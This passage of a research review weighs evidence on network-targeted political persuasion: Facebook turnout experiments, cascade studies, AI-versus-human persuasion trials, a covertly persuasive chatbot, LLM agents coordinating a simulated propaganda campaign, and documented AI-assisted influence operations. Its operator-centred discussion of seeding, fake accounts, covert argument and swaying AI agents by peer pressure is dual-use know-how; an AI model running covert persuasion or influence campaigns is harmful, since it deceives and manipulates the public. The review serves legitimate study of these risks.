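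The banner with faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, or about one extra vote per 256 recipients. Without the faces, it had no detectable effect. Each close friend who received the banner with faces raised a person's chance of voting by another 0.224 points. Close friendships were the fifth of friendships with the most interaction on Facebook, about ten per user. An average user's other 139 friends had no detectable effect on whether the user voted.

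Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017). They counted only the top tenth of friendships as close, or about five per user.

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on turnout (percentage points) | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Effect of each close friend who got the banner (points) | 0.224 | 0.10 |
| Extra votes from the direct effect | 60,000 | 90,000 |
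| Extra votes through close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |
| Further votes for each direct vote | 4.7 | 2 |

The totals may be too low because they leave out any extra votes among users whom the researchers could not match to a voting record. The ratios in the last row are very uncertain. Although 61 million people took part in 2010, the comparison depends on the 1% who saw no banner, and the researchers could probably match only about 60,000 of those to voting records. The direct effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.06 to 0.72 points. In 2012, the researchers could distinguish the direct effect from chance only after adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010.

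Many people who saw the banner would have voted anyway but could still prompt their friends by clicking the button, so the ratios also don't mean that each new voter persuaded two to five friends. When people clicked in 2010, Facebook showed their faces in friends' banners and could add stories about them to friends' feeds. Facebook itself was passing on some of the prompts, which an outside operator would have to leave to the seeds.

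If an operator reached 10,000 people with an equally effective message, the 2010 figures imply 39 extra votes directly and about 180 through friends. The 2012 figures imply 24 and about 50. Spillover could therefore account for most of a campaign's effect and still be small in absolute terms. Both experiments also tested appeals to do something that most people already approved of, so they don't show whether people who change sides lead their friends to change too.

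The finding about close friends is probably the most useful one for choosing seeds. Someone with 1,000 Facebook friends may have no more close friends than someone with 150, so a friend count is a poor guide to how many votes a person could bring in. Quelle and colleagues' newer data also suggest that close ties matter more, since influence was strongest between people who followed each other.

### Who is influential, and who can be influenced

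Aral and Walker (2012), in *Identifying Influential and Susceptible Members of Social Networks*, used a Facebook app for sharing opinions about films to study how people differ in influence and susceptibility. When someone used the app, for example to rate a film, it notified a random selection of that person's friends. Over 44 days, 7,730 users generated 41,686 notifications, which brought in 976 new users, or about one for every 43 notifications and one for every eight existing users.

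Men were 49% more influential than women, and people over 31 were 51% more influential than those under 18. Influential people tended to be hard to influence, and almost nobody was both highly influential and easily influenced. So the most valuable seeds may indeed be the hardest to persuade. Influential people also tended to be friends with each other, which could help a message spread once it reaches one of them, although their friends were no easier to influence than average.

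These scores were based on age, sex and relationship status, not on anyone's position in the network. The experiment randomised who received notifications but not who used the app, and men who install a film app may differ from other men. The Bluesky data also suggest that prominent people are not always reluctant to adopt new things. Academics who were more central on Twitter were more likely to move to Bluesky, though many may have had their own reasons.

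### Picking influencers in advance

An operator has to choose seeds before knowing how far their posts will spread. Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011), in *Everyone's an Influencer*, tested how well that spread can be predicted, using 74 million postings of links by 1.6 million Twitter users in 2009. They counted each original post and all the reposts that followed from it as one cascade, and used the first month of data to predict the size of each user's cascades in the second. The average cascade contained 1.14 posts, or about one repost for every seven original posts.

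Only two things helped with the prediction: how many followers a user had, and how often those followers had reposted the user's links before. Together they predicted the average for a group of similar users almost perfectly, but explained only about a third of the variation between individuals. Large cascades usually started with popular users whose links had often been reposted, but most such users didn't start large cascades. Ratings of how interesting the content was did not improve the predictions.

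Bakshy and colleagues concluded that marketers should spread their money over many people instead of looking for exceptional ones. They assumed that each person paid to post charges one cent per follower, and that finding and recruiting that person adds a fixed cost. When recruiting was free, the least influential users gave over 15 times as much influence per dollar as the most influential. Fairly ordinary users were still the best value when recruiting cost $100 each, and the most influential users became the best value only at about $1,000.

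An AI system that did the recruiting could bring the fixed cost close to zero, which would favour ordinary users. This fits the theoretical case for adding more random seeds. But the price per follower assumes that posts are paid for. If an operator persuades people instead of paying them, someone with 10,000 followers might take no more effort to recruit than someone with 100, and would then be the better target.

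The study can't settle this, because it recorded links that people chose to post themselves. Homophily may also have inflated the measured influence, as Bakshy and colleagues acknowledge. Two of them later co-wrote *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues), which treated the question of how predictable success is as still open, partly because nobody had specified it well enough.

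### How far posts travel

Later and larger datasets confirmed that most cascades are tiny. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) traced about a billion cascades on Twitter and found an average size of 1.3 posts. About 99% of posts came from the person who introduced the content or that person's direct followers, and only one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 posts. *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goldstein, Watts and Goel, 2012) had already found very similar patterns in seven online settings, including games and messaging.

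A cascade can be very large without having spread from friend to friend. Goel and colleagues measured the shape of each cascade by the average number of steps between each pair of people in it. The average is 1.8 when one person tells nine others directly, and 3.7 when the same ten people pass the message along a line. When a large audience gets the message directly from one account, the average stays at about 2, however large the audience gets.

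Among pictures and videos with at least 10,000 reposts, the typical figure was below 3. Petitions spread more in chains, with a typical figure between 7 and 8, perhaps because few large accounts promote them. The number of times a post was shared had little to do with the shape of its spread. Goel and colleagues conclude that popularity depends mostly on the largest single broadcast, so an operator who wants a huge audience for one post should probably look for an account that already has a huge following.

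González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, partly confirm and partly change this picture. They studied the roughly one billion posts that US adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. Unlike the researchers who studied Twitter, they knew how many people saw each post and didn't have to infer its path. Most posts did not spread far, and ordinary content spread mainly through Pages, a type of account that can have any number of followers.

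Misinformation spread differently, moving more slowly through long chains of individual users, but it still reached millions of people. González-Bailón and colleagues think Facebook's own rules were the likely cause. Facebook reduced the visibility of Pages and Groups that repeatedly posted false content, but the policy did not cover individual users, so misinformation could still spread through them. This explanation is plausible but hard to check from observational data, and Meta did not give the academic researchers all the details they requested about its interventions. If it is right, seeding individual users becomes more useful to an operator when a platform restricts large accounts.

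### The few who share most and see most

Those chains relied on a small number of very active users, often called supersharers. Their posting history makes them easy to find and they need little encouragement to pass things on, so they look like attractive seeds, but their followers may mostly agree with them already.

This seems to have happened to the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American users several times during the election campaign and collected the posts of every account they followed. By election day, 75–80% of exposures to posts from foreign influence campaigns, most of them Russian, came through retweets, mainly by ordinary accounts. Real people were therefore spreading the campaign's messages, but strong Republicans received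 about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, and few of them needed persuading to vote for Donald Trump.

Some concentration of exposure is normal on Twitter, where the most exposed 1% of users accounted for 24% of exposures to national news media and 37% of those to politicians. For the Russian accounts, the most exposed 1% accounted for 70% of exposures, and the top 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

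Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. For all but one of 18 measures of attitudes and perceived polarization, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. They cite field experiments in which targeted political advertisements moved attitudes by about 0.01 standard deviations, one twentieth as much. Their study could easily have missed an effect that small.

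The estimate for votes is more precise. Exposure was associated with a change of −0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90% range from −1.15 to +0.78. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so even the top of that range would be about 0.16 points among all adults, which is small but could matter in a very close state.

These are averages over all users, and 1% of the sample is 15 people. The study can't show what heavy exposure would do to people who were still undecided, because hardly any of them received it. It was also observational, covered only Twitter, and counted posts that appeared in people's feeds whether or not they read them. It relied on Twitter's list of Russian accounts, so any that the company failed to detect are missing.

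The Facebook data from 2020 confirm that a few users can spread much of the content, but they don't measure beliefs. More recent campaigns have used AI to write their posts, but better posts would help little if they still went mainly to people who already agreed.

### Choosing seeds or controlling the feed

In its voting experiments, Facebook delivered the message directly instead of recruiting seeds. The second experiment showed how much placement may matter. The banner above the feed affected close friends of the users who saw it, but stories inside the feed about friends' voting had no detectable spillover. Jones and colleagues suggest that the stories got lost among other posts, though the stories also lacked the banner's button and link to polling places.

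There is good evidence that platforms can control how far content spreads. González-Bailón and colleagues report that the spread and reach of misinformation fell sharply when Facebook took emergency measures around the 2020 election, including a "virality circuit breaker", although other things were changing at the same time. An operator who can only choose which accounts to seed with content has no comparable power.

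Researchers have found it harder to show that the feed changes opinions. During the same election, Meta and outside academics randomly altered what some users saw. Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* lists the resulting papers, and one title reports that reshares "amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions". This finding matters for seeding as well as ranking, because seeded posts spread from user to user through resharing. Another paper concluded that like-minded sources on Facebook were common but not polarizing.

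Newer experiments have tried more specific changes, and researchers can now run them without a platform's help. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes how a browser extension can reorder a feed as someone reads it, and how researchers have used language models to sort posts by the values they express. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) discusses an experiment on X that moved posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity up or down in the feed.

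*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared five ranking algorithms with an unaltered feed. It tracked what consenting participants saw and did, and surveyed their political attitudes several times. Four of the algorithms aimed to reduce polarization. The fifth added news to people's feeds, which had reduced polarization in a similar earlier field experiment. So the null results from 2020 don't show that ranking never affects attitudes. The effect may depend on which posts the algorithm moves, and an algorithm can promote hostile posts as well as demote them.

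People who don't control the feed can still influence what surrounds a post. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), researchers paid to show Facebook posts, each with two comments already on it, to about a million people who didn't know they were in an experiment. The comments affected how people engaged with the posts, especially in conservative areas, where engagement had been lowest. A couple of fake accounts could write such comments without knowing anything about the readers' networks, but they would need to comment early on a post that many people will see.

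Feed experiments may also understate what a platform could do. They usually change the feeds of scattered individuals while most of their friends see the normal version, so they mainly measure direct effects. In the 2010 voting experiment, the direct effect accounted for only 60,000 of an estimated 340,000 extra votes. If opinions spread between close friends as voting did, changing everyone's feed at once could have a much larger effect than changing a few thousand.

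## Experiments with AI persuaders and simulated networks

An AI system that runs a network-targeting campaign first has to convince its seeds. Researchers have measured this step well, at least for people who agree to a conversation. They know much less about what happens when the seeds talk to others. Most evidence on that comes from bots in group games or from simulations in which language models play every participant.

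### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI system or a human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

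AI moved opinion by about 13 points more than the control chat did, and every group of humans moved it less.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The humans had an incentive to try hard, because the best in each expert group won prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. Later, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. They then reached 9.7 points, still 4.1 points behind the AI in the same study.

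AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. The researchers randomised the speed limit, but the link between claims and persuasion is only a correlation, so some other feature of long, fast replies could explain AI's advantage.

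In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a control chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. AI can therefore change what people do as well as what they say in a survey, although donating part of a £1 bonus is a small act.

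Among participants who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI. The hypothetical campaign in the first section won over far fewer, one in ten. But these participants had signed up for paid studies, and an operator can't count on having a stranger's attention for 15 minutes.

Most of the effect also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated their views again five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A campaign that relies on seeds to spread its message probably needs them to start soon after they are persuaded.

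The experiments don't show whether well-connected people are harder to convince. The researchers compared AI's lead over humans across 14 demographic, political and psychological traits of the listener, none of which measured social connections. The nearest hint is that AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). People whom others consult about politics may well be in the better-informed group.

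### Covert argument in everyday use

In those experiments, the researchers made sure a persuasive conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the opportunity for one has to come up by itself. They built a chatbot with the usual features and had 3,160 registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks before the experiment began.

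For the next eight weeks, one group used a version of the chatbot that argued against their existing view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else used the unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The covert version moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, these would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate has a 95% range from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true shift could easily be zero. On the finer scale, which combined three questions, the covert effect was barely statistically significant.

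The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then gave all users an economics news story and suggestions for conversations about money, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

Even among people who received the covert argument, the estimated effect was only 0.07 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to argue were no more persuaded. A typical covert mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 words of argument in the open chat, so the weaker effect fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that quantity matters.

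Timing may explain part of the difference. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many of the covert mentions were weeks old by the final survey. If the 21 points faded as fast as the opinion shifts in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, only about 3 points would remain after ten months.

The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it. They still used it as much as the others during the experiment. A company that pushed harder would presumably persuade more people but also annoy more of them.

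The open chat worked even though people rated it as far more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chat on a neutral topic. An explicit warning does seem to help, however. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people in the UK talked to the same persuasive chatbot with different disclosures, and disclosing its persuasive intent made it less persuasive. An operator may therefore have more need to hide who is behind the argument, and why, than to hide the argument itself.

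On these results, the best method depends on the actor. An operator who gets 10,000 people into an open conversation might gain about 2,100 supporters, at least for a while. A company with ten million chatbot users might gain 100,000 through covert mentions. This assumes that the 1-point estimate is right and that its users chat as often as the participants, whom the researchers paid to have at least ten conversations a week. The company wouldn't need to know anything about its users' friends.

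### Does a persuaded person pass it on?

Neither of these teams surveyed the participants' friends. No published experiment seems to have used AI to persuade some people and then measured the views of the people they know. This is a serious gap because network targeting depends on influence spreading from the first group to the second. For now, the best evidence on that spread comes from studies of health advice, voting and product adoption.

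The existing experiments suggest that AI's advantage won't carry over to the second step. Someone who has just heard 37 claims from a chatbot will remember a few of them and, if she brings the subject up at all, repeat them at human speed. She is then an ordinary member of the public making an argument, and such people moved strangers by 4.7 points when the researchers paid them to try. She may do better with her friends, who trust her. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's lead over human strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows.

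In the first section's hypothetical campaign, ten direct converts brought in two more people. A better AI persuader could convert many more people directly, and the number they bring in would rise in proportion, but the ratio between the two depends on what people say to their friends.

Researchers could test this by randomly choosing who talks to the AI and then surveying their close friends, much as Facebook's voting experiments compared the friends of people who did and didn't see a banner. The study would have to be large, because the effect on friends might be only a point or two, and Velez and colleagues couldn't distinguish a 1-point shift in votes from zero with 2,566 people.

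An operator could also supply fake friends instead of relying on real ones. Sasaki (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested a small version of this in three-way text conversations between a person, an AI persuader and a second AI agent that played a fellow listener. People changed their attitudes more when the second agent appeared to be persuaded, and became more accepting of the argument at that moment. The effect was greatest when the conversation began with an icebreaker. People changed their attitudes less when the second agent resisted the argument.

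This directly supports one part of the argument about AI swarms, that apparent agreement from a peer can make a message more persuasive. Labelling the peer as a bot might not remove the effect. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* describes a game that rewards people for being in the minority, in which 30% of participants followed the crowd anyway. Half of the participants knew that the others were bots, and this made no credible difference to how they behaved. But copying a move in a game is very different from adopting a political view, so the result may not apply to political persuasion.

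### Bots inside human groups

Researchers have also put simple bots into groups of interacting people to test whether a few bots can change what the whole group does. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, used a game in which each player tries to pick a colour that none of their neighbours has. A group can get stuck when every player has made the best choice available given their neighbours' colours but some neighbours still share a colour, and someone then has to make a move that looks wrong to resolve the conflict.

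The study involved 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20 players. In 200 of these networks, three of the players were bots, and the researchers varied how often the bots chose at random and where they were placed in the network. Bots that acted slightly randomly from central positions sped up the median solution by 55.6%. The benefit was greatest for hard problems. People also began to play differently with other people, so the effect reached beyond the bots' neighbours.

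This is the clearest evidence here that an artificial agent's network position can change a human group's outcome. But the players all wanted the same thing and the bots helped them get it, so the experiment doesn't show that a central bot could lead people toward something they would otherwise reject.

*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports a later experiment in which players' own interests conflicted with the group's. Groups of 16 people played 30 rounds, and in each round a player could either pay five cents per neighbour to give every neighbour ten cents, or pay nothing. The group earned the most if everyone paid, but each player earned more by keeping the money. Players could also occasionally make or break a tie with someone.

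Most of the groups also had 16 bots, each tied to one person. Bots that always cooperated had little effect, as did bots that copied what their human neighbour did in the previous round. Other bots offered people extra chances to change their ties, and the effect depended on which changes they offered.

| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65% | 36% |
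| Extra changes to random ties | 67% | 68% |
| New ties to people who had cooperated | 70% | 32% |
| Cutting ties to people who had not cooperated | 60% | 79% |

Bots that tried to lead by example failed, while bots that helped people avoid uncooperative neighbours succeeded. Introducing people to cooperators let uncooperative players connect to more people they could exploit. The successful bots worked even when players knew which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from bots.

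In a further test, a single bot with five ties was enough to raise cooperation. It first moved its own ties from uncooperative players to cooperative ones. It then suggested that the people it was tied to drop uncooperative neighbours, and once they had none left, it offered them ties to more cooperators. The bot drifted to the edge of the network during the game, so it didn't need to stay central.

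There were only eight groups per condition, but the differences were large. The bots changed the network instead of choosing seeds within it, which was possible because the game let them offer people new ties or a chance to cut old ones. A social media platform does something similar when it recommends accounts to follow. An outside operator can introduce people to each other, but has much less control over whom they stop listening to.

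The shape of a network doesn't always matter. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, had groups of 24 people play a similar game on five fixed networks, from separate cliques to a random arrangement, and found no significant effect on average contributions. In Stewart and colleagues' voting game, where the arrangement did matter, stubborn bots mostly produced deadlock. None of these bots could talk, and a bot that can argue might do more, but experiments with people have not yet combined a persuasive language model with controlled placement in the network.

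### Simulated societies

Researchers can study AI persuasion in networks through simulations where language models play both the persuaders and the audience. These simulations are easy to repeat and record who saw each message. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) used five networks of 18 to 42 agents, with ties copied from real Twitter networks. In each run, all the agents used the same model (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro) and discussed one of 55 policy statements for ten rounds. Either one agent argued for the statement, or two agents argued on opposite sides. After each round, the researchers measured the remaining agents' views on a scale from 0 to 1, using the probabilities the model gave to seven possible answers.

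With one persuader, 69–83% of agents in the four sparser networks moved at least 0.1 toward its position, but only 22–52% did in the densest network. With two persuaders, more agents moved toward the statement in the densest network than in the sparser ones. Only one of the five networks was dense, so something else about it could explain both results.

When there were two persuaders, agents who saw more of one persuader's own posts tended to move toward that side in the next round. Over a full run, with about 50 such posts per side, the total shift was between 0.16 and 0.32. Posts relayed by other agents had less influence. For the persuader arguing against the statement, their total effect was between 0.015 and 0.053. For the one arguing in favour, only two of the four models showed a significant effect in the expected direction.

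With a lone persuader, neither direct nor relayed posts were consistently linked to changes in opinion in the next round. The paper's title is therefore stronger than the evidence, which shows at most a modest cascade. The experiment also provides little evidence about how to choose seeds, because the lone persuader always held the most-followed position. The researchers gave agents closer to that position more favourable starting views, which makes it hard to separate the effects of position and prior opinion.

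Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated an influence operation on an imitation of X. All 50 agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators told to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, and half of them were sympathetic to the campaign. The researchers tested three versions of the operation and ran each three times. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third, they also held regular strategy discussions.

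Knowing who their teammates were was enough to make the operators concentrate their re-shares on one another's posts. The share of their re-shares that went to those posts rose from 82% to 96%, and was 94% with discussions. Ordinary users re-shared each operator post 0.75 times on average in the first version, 1.02 times when the operators knew their teammates, and 1.19 times with discussions. The average cascade grew from 3.8 posts to 4.3 and then 4.6 across the same three versions. However, the operators did not reach a more diverse audience.

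Ballon's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026), the University of Southern California's announcement of the study, reports that a later version with 500 agents gave consistent results. It quotes Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, as saying that such automated coordination is "already technically possible". This is reasonable, but the operators had more help than the announcement suggests. The paper's main text says that they received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, while its appendix describes the second version's prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination".

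The simulation is much weaker evidence about the effect on an audience. More than 80% of the sympathetic agents used the hashtag after seeing ten or fewer of the operators' posts, while unsympathetic agents took longer, but an agent can use a hashtag without agreeing with it. The operators also made up a fifth of the population, which would be very hard to achieve outside a small forum.

### Agents that conform too readily

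How far a message spreads in such a simulation depends on how easily the agents give in to their peers, which varies greatly between models. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) placed agents in networks ranging from regular lattices to random graphs. They repeatedly asked each agent a yes-or-no question, reminding it of its previous answer and telling it what share of its peers disagreed. They also varied the topic and whether the question concerned a value, a belief, an attitude, an opinion or an intention.

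The agents barely reacted when few of their peers disagreed with them, switched abruptly once disagreement reached a certain level, and changed little beyond that. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when over 70% of its peers disagreed, whereas ChatGPT-4o-mini switched when only a minority disagreed. The same covert campaign could therefore succeed in one simulated society and fail in another that differs only in the model. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert say they make no claims about how humans act.

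This also complicates experiments on tipping points. Orlando and colleagues cite several studies, including Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), as evidence that language-model agents can settle on shared conventions without explicit rules. A committed minority might overturn such a convention, as in the human naming game. But the size of the minority needed would probably depend on how readily the chosen model conforms, so it can't simply be used in place of the 25% that Centola and colleagues found among people.

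Real people also differ from one another more than copies of one model do. Suppose a forum has 100 members, some of them an operator's fake accounts that all express one view, and every real member adopts that view once 30% of the forum expresses it. With 29 fake accounts, no real members adopt the view, but with 30, all 70 do. Now suppose instead that a fifth of the real members never adopt the view and the others have thresholds spread evenly between 20% and 100%. About 22 real members then adopt it with 29 fake accounts, and about 23 with 30. A simulation with identical agents would show a tipping point that doesn't exist in the more varied group.

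Giving each agent a different persona doesn't reliably solve this. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network of Generalist and Specialist Large Language Models*, ran 2,560 simulations with 48 agents each, using small models from the Llama 3 family. The agents judged whether statements about medical treatments were correct, and in each round they saw a summary of their neighbours' answers. When all the agents shared a model and a role, they began in complete agreement. When the researchers gave them different roles, such as physician or mathematician, 65% of the simulations still began in complete agreement.

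Agents with different roles changed their answers more often, but mostly went back and forth, and the overall level of agreement hardly changed. Using models with different specialist training made a much bigger difference. Average agreement began at about 70% and rose during the discussion. The shape of the network mattered less than which models were in it. The overall mix of opinions predicted the final level of agreement slightly better than the opinions of each agent's neighbours did, which suggests that such a society may be poorly suited to studying network position.

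The statements had right answers, so political opinions might behave differently. But *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* describes a similar problem with policy questions. When two persuaders competed, the agents' average views ended close to the same model's answers on the topic without a network. A researcher could mistake the model's own leanings for the result of a debate.

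Simulated users are also unusually attentive. Orlando and colleagues' agents received up to 100 recommended posts in each round and, unlike real users, were never distracted by work or bored with politics. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, one of the main difficulties was getting people to encounter the subject at all. A simulation that leaves out this difficulty will probably exaggerate what a campaign can achieve, even if its agents respond to each message exactly as people would.

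A good test would be to have the agents play a game that people have already played, such as Stewart and colleagues' voting game, and see whether the agents reproduce the human results without adjustment. Until a simulation passes tests like this, it is more useful for suggesting experiments than for predicting how many people a campaign would persuade.

The simulations are better evidence about AI agents, which increasingly read and answer one another's messages. If an agent changes its answer when a minority of its peers disagree, an operator could try to influence the agents people consult rather than the people themselves. This would take far fewer fake accounts against a model that conforms as readily as ChatGPT-4o-mini than against one like Gemini 1.5 Flash.

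## Documented AI-assisted campaigns aimed at the public

Governments, companies and individuals use AI to run covert campaigns. In 2026, AI developers, platforms and journalists described roughly twenty of them. These case reports show what operators do outside experiments, including whether they use social networks. They are much less useful for judging how many people changed their minds, because investigators have no comparison group and usually see only part of a campaign.

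### How investigators rate reach

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposed the six categories that AI companies now use to rate how far an influence operation has spread. An operation's category depends on where the operators first placed a message and whether it then spread to new communities.

| Category | How far the message has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no breakout on any |
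| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media carry it |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

Volume alone doesn't raise the rating. A Polish operation that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes was still Category One because nobody else took it up.

Nimmo thinks it isn't practical to measure changes in opinion while an operation is running. But a message has to reach people before it can persuade them, and outsiders can see it pass from one community to another. A higher category therefore means, at most, a better opportunity to persuade. For example, in 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns, which puts the operation in Category Six. Fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and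 about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt.

The scale suits operations that aim for wide exposure, but *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works poorly for those that build relationships or join a community. An operator who won the trust of 30 activists in one party might achieve a lot and still rate no higher than Category One.

### What an AI developer can see

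Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. A social media platform usually notices an operation once its posts are circulating. An AI developer may see it earlier, while the operators are planning the campaign, choosing targets and writing the material, but cannot observe it after the posts go out. Anthropic therefore has to rely on public sources and data from other companies to estimate an operation's reach.

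AI developers have strong evidence of what their models did in a campaign, but weak evidence of how it affected the audience. In Kenya, for example, one person had Claude write batches of 50 tweets that praised the energy minister and attacked the opposition. Anthropic rated the campaign Category One and wrote that it failed to "reach or influence any real people". The category can be checked, but a lack of visible reactions doesn't prove that nobody read the tweets.

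The ratings are also rough. Anthropic put a Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because its videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them. That seems closer to Category Two under Nimmo's definitions.

### Fake newsrooms and rented crowds

LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites. Each had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the network's output. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude wrote some from scratch and adapted others from real journalism, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences.

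Anthropic concluded that LKM changed its political positions to suit paying clients, although Anthropic could not confirm who they were. It found signs of a client with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), but only 318 articles, less than 4% of the total, focused on the DRC.

The operators chose which countries, languages and political leanings to target, and used the commenting accounts to simulate a crowd. None of this required knowing who talks to whom. Anthropic rated the network Category Two and found that most of the articles drew little visible engagement. It says it stopped the network before it could build an audience. But the operators registered the sites in mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December 2025 onward, so the network probably had several months to find readers and mostly failed.

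BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build an election manipulation platform and sold access to it. The company loaded the platform with census data and millions of voter records, and used them to target disputes over race, religion and royalty in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. It also ran a fake news site and about 1,000 fake accounts on X.

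This is still demographic targeting, because census and electoral data don't show whom people listen to. The data also don't provide a way to get a message to them. Spread evenly, 1,000 accounts would come to fewer than five per constituency, a far smaller share than the committed minorities that tipped Centola and colleagues' groups.

The company's dashboard showed millions of likes and views for one senior official's account. Anthropic could not verify those figures, and there is good reason to doubt that they represent real people, because the platform let users set how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. The outside evidence supports only Category Two, with no sign that the material spread among real communities.

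Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes another commercial network, an Israeli operation probably working for several clients, that posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists in countries including France, Togo and Australia. In a tactic the operators called "Mother-Child", automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments under posts from the network's main accounts, to help those accounts reach more people.

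About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram accounts. Even if all 1,044 Instagram accounts that Meta removed had followed one another, they would make up less than 0.5% of those followers. The operators could have bought other followers elsewhere, and following an account doesn't show that someone was persuaded. But the count comes from the platform rather than a sales dashboard. The tactic targets the ranking algorithm instead of any particular person, which makes sense for an operator who can't control the feed directly.

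### Audiences that already existed

State media had the widest authentic reach in Anthropic's report. Four people used Claude to prepare material for Russian outlets including Sputnik and RT. One, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, turned local news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Others used it to write for Latin American readers or to draft captions and voiceover scripts for live television. The published material that Anthropic could match to Claude's text ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that aired.

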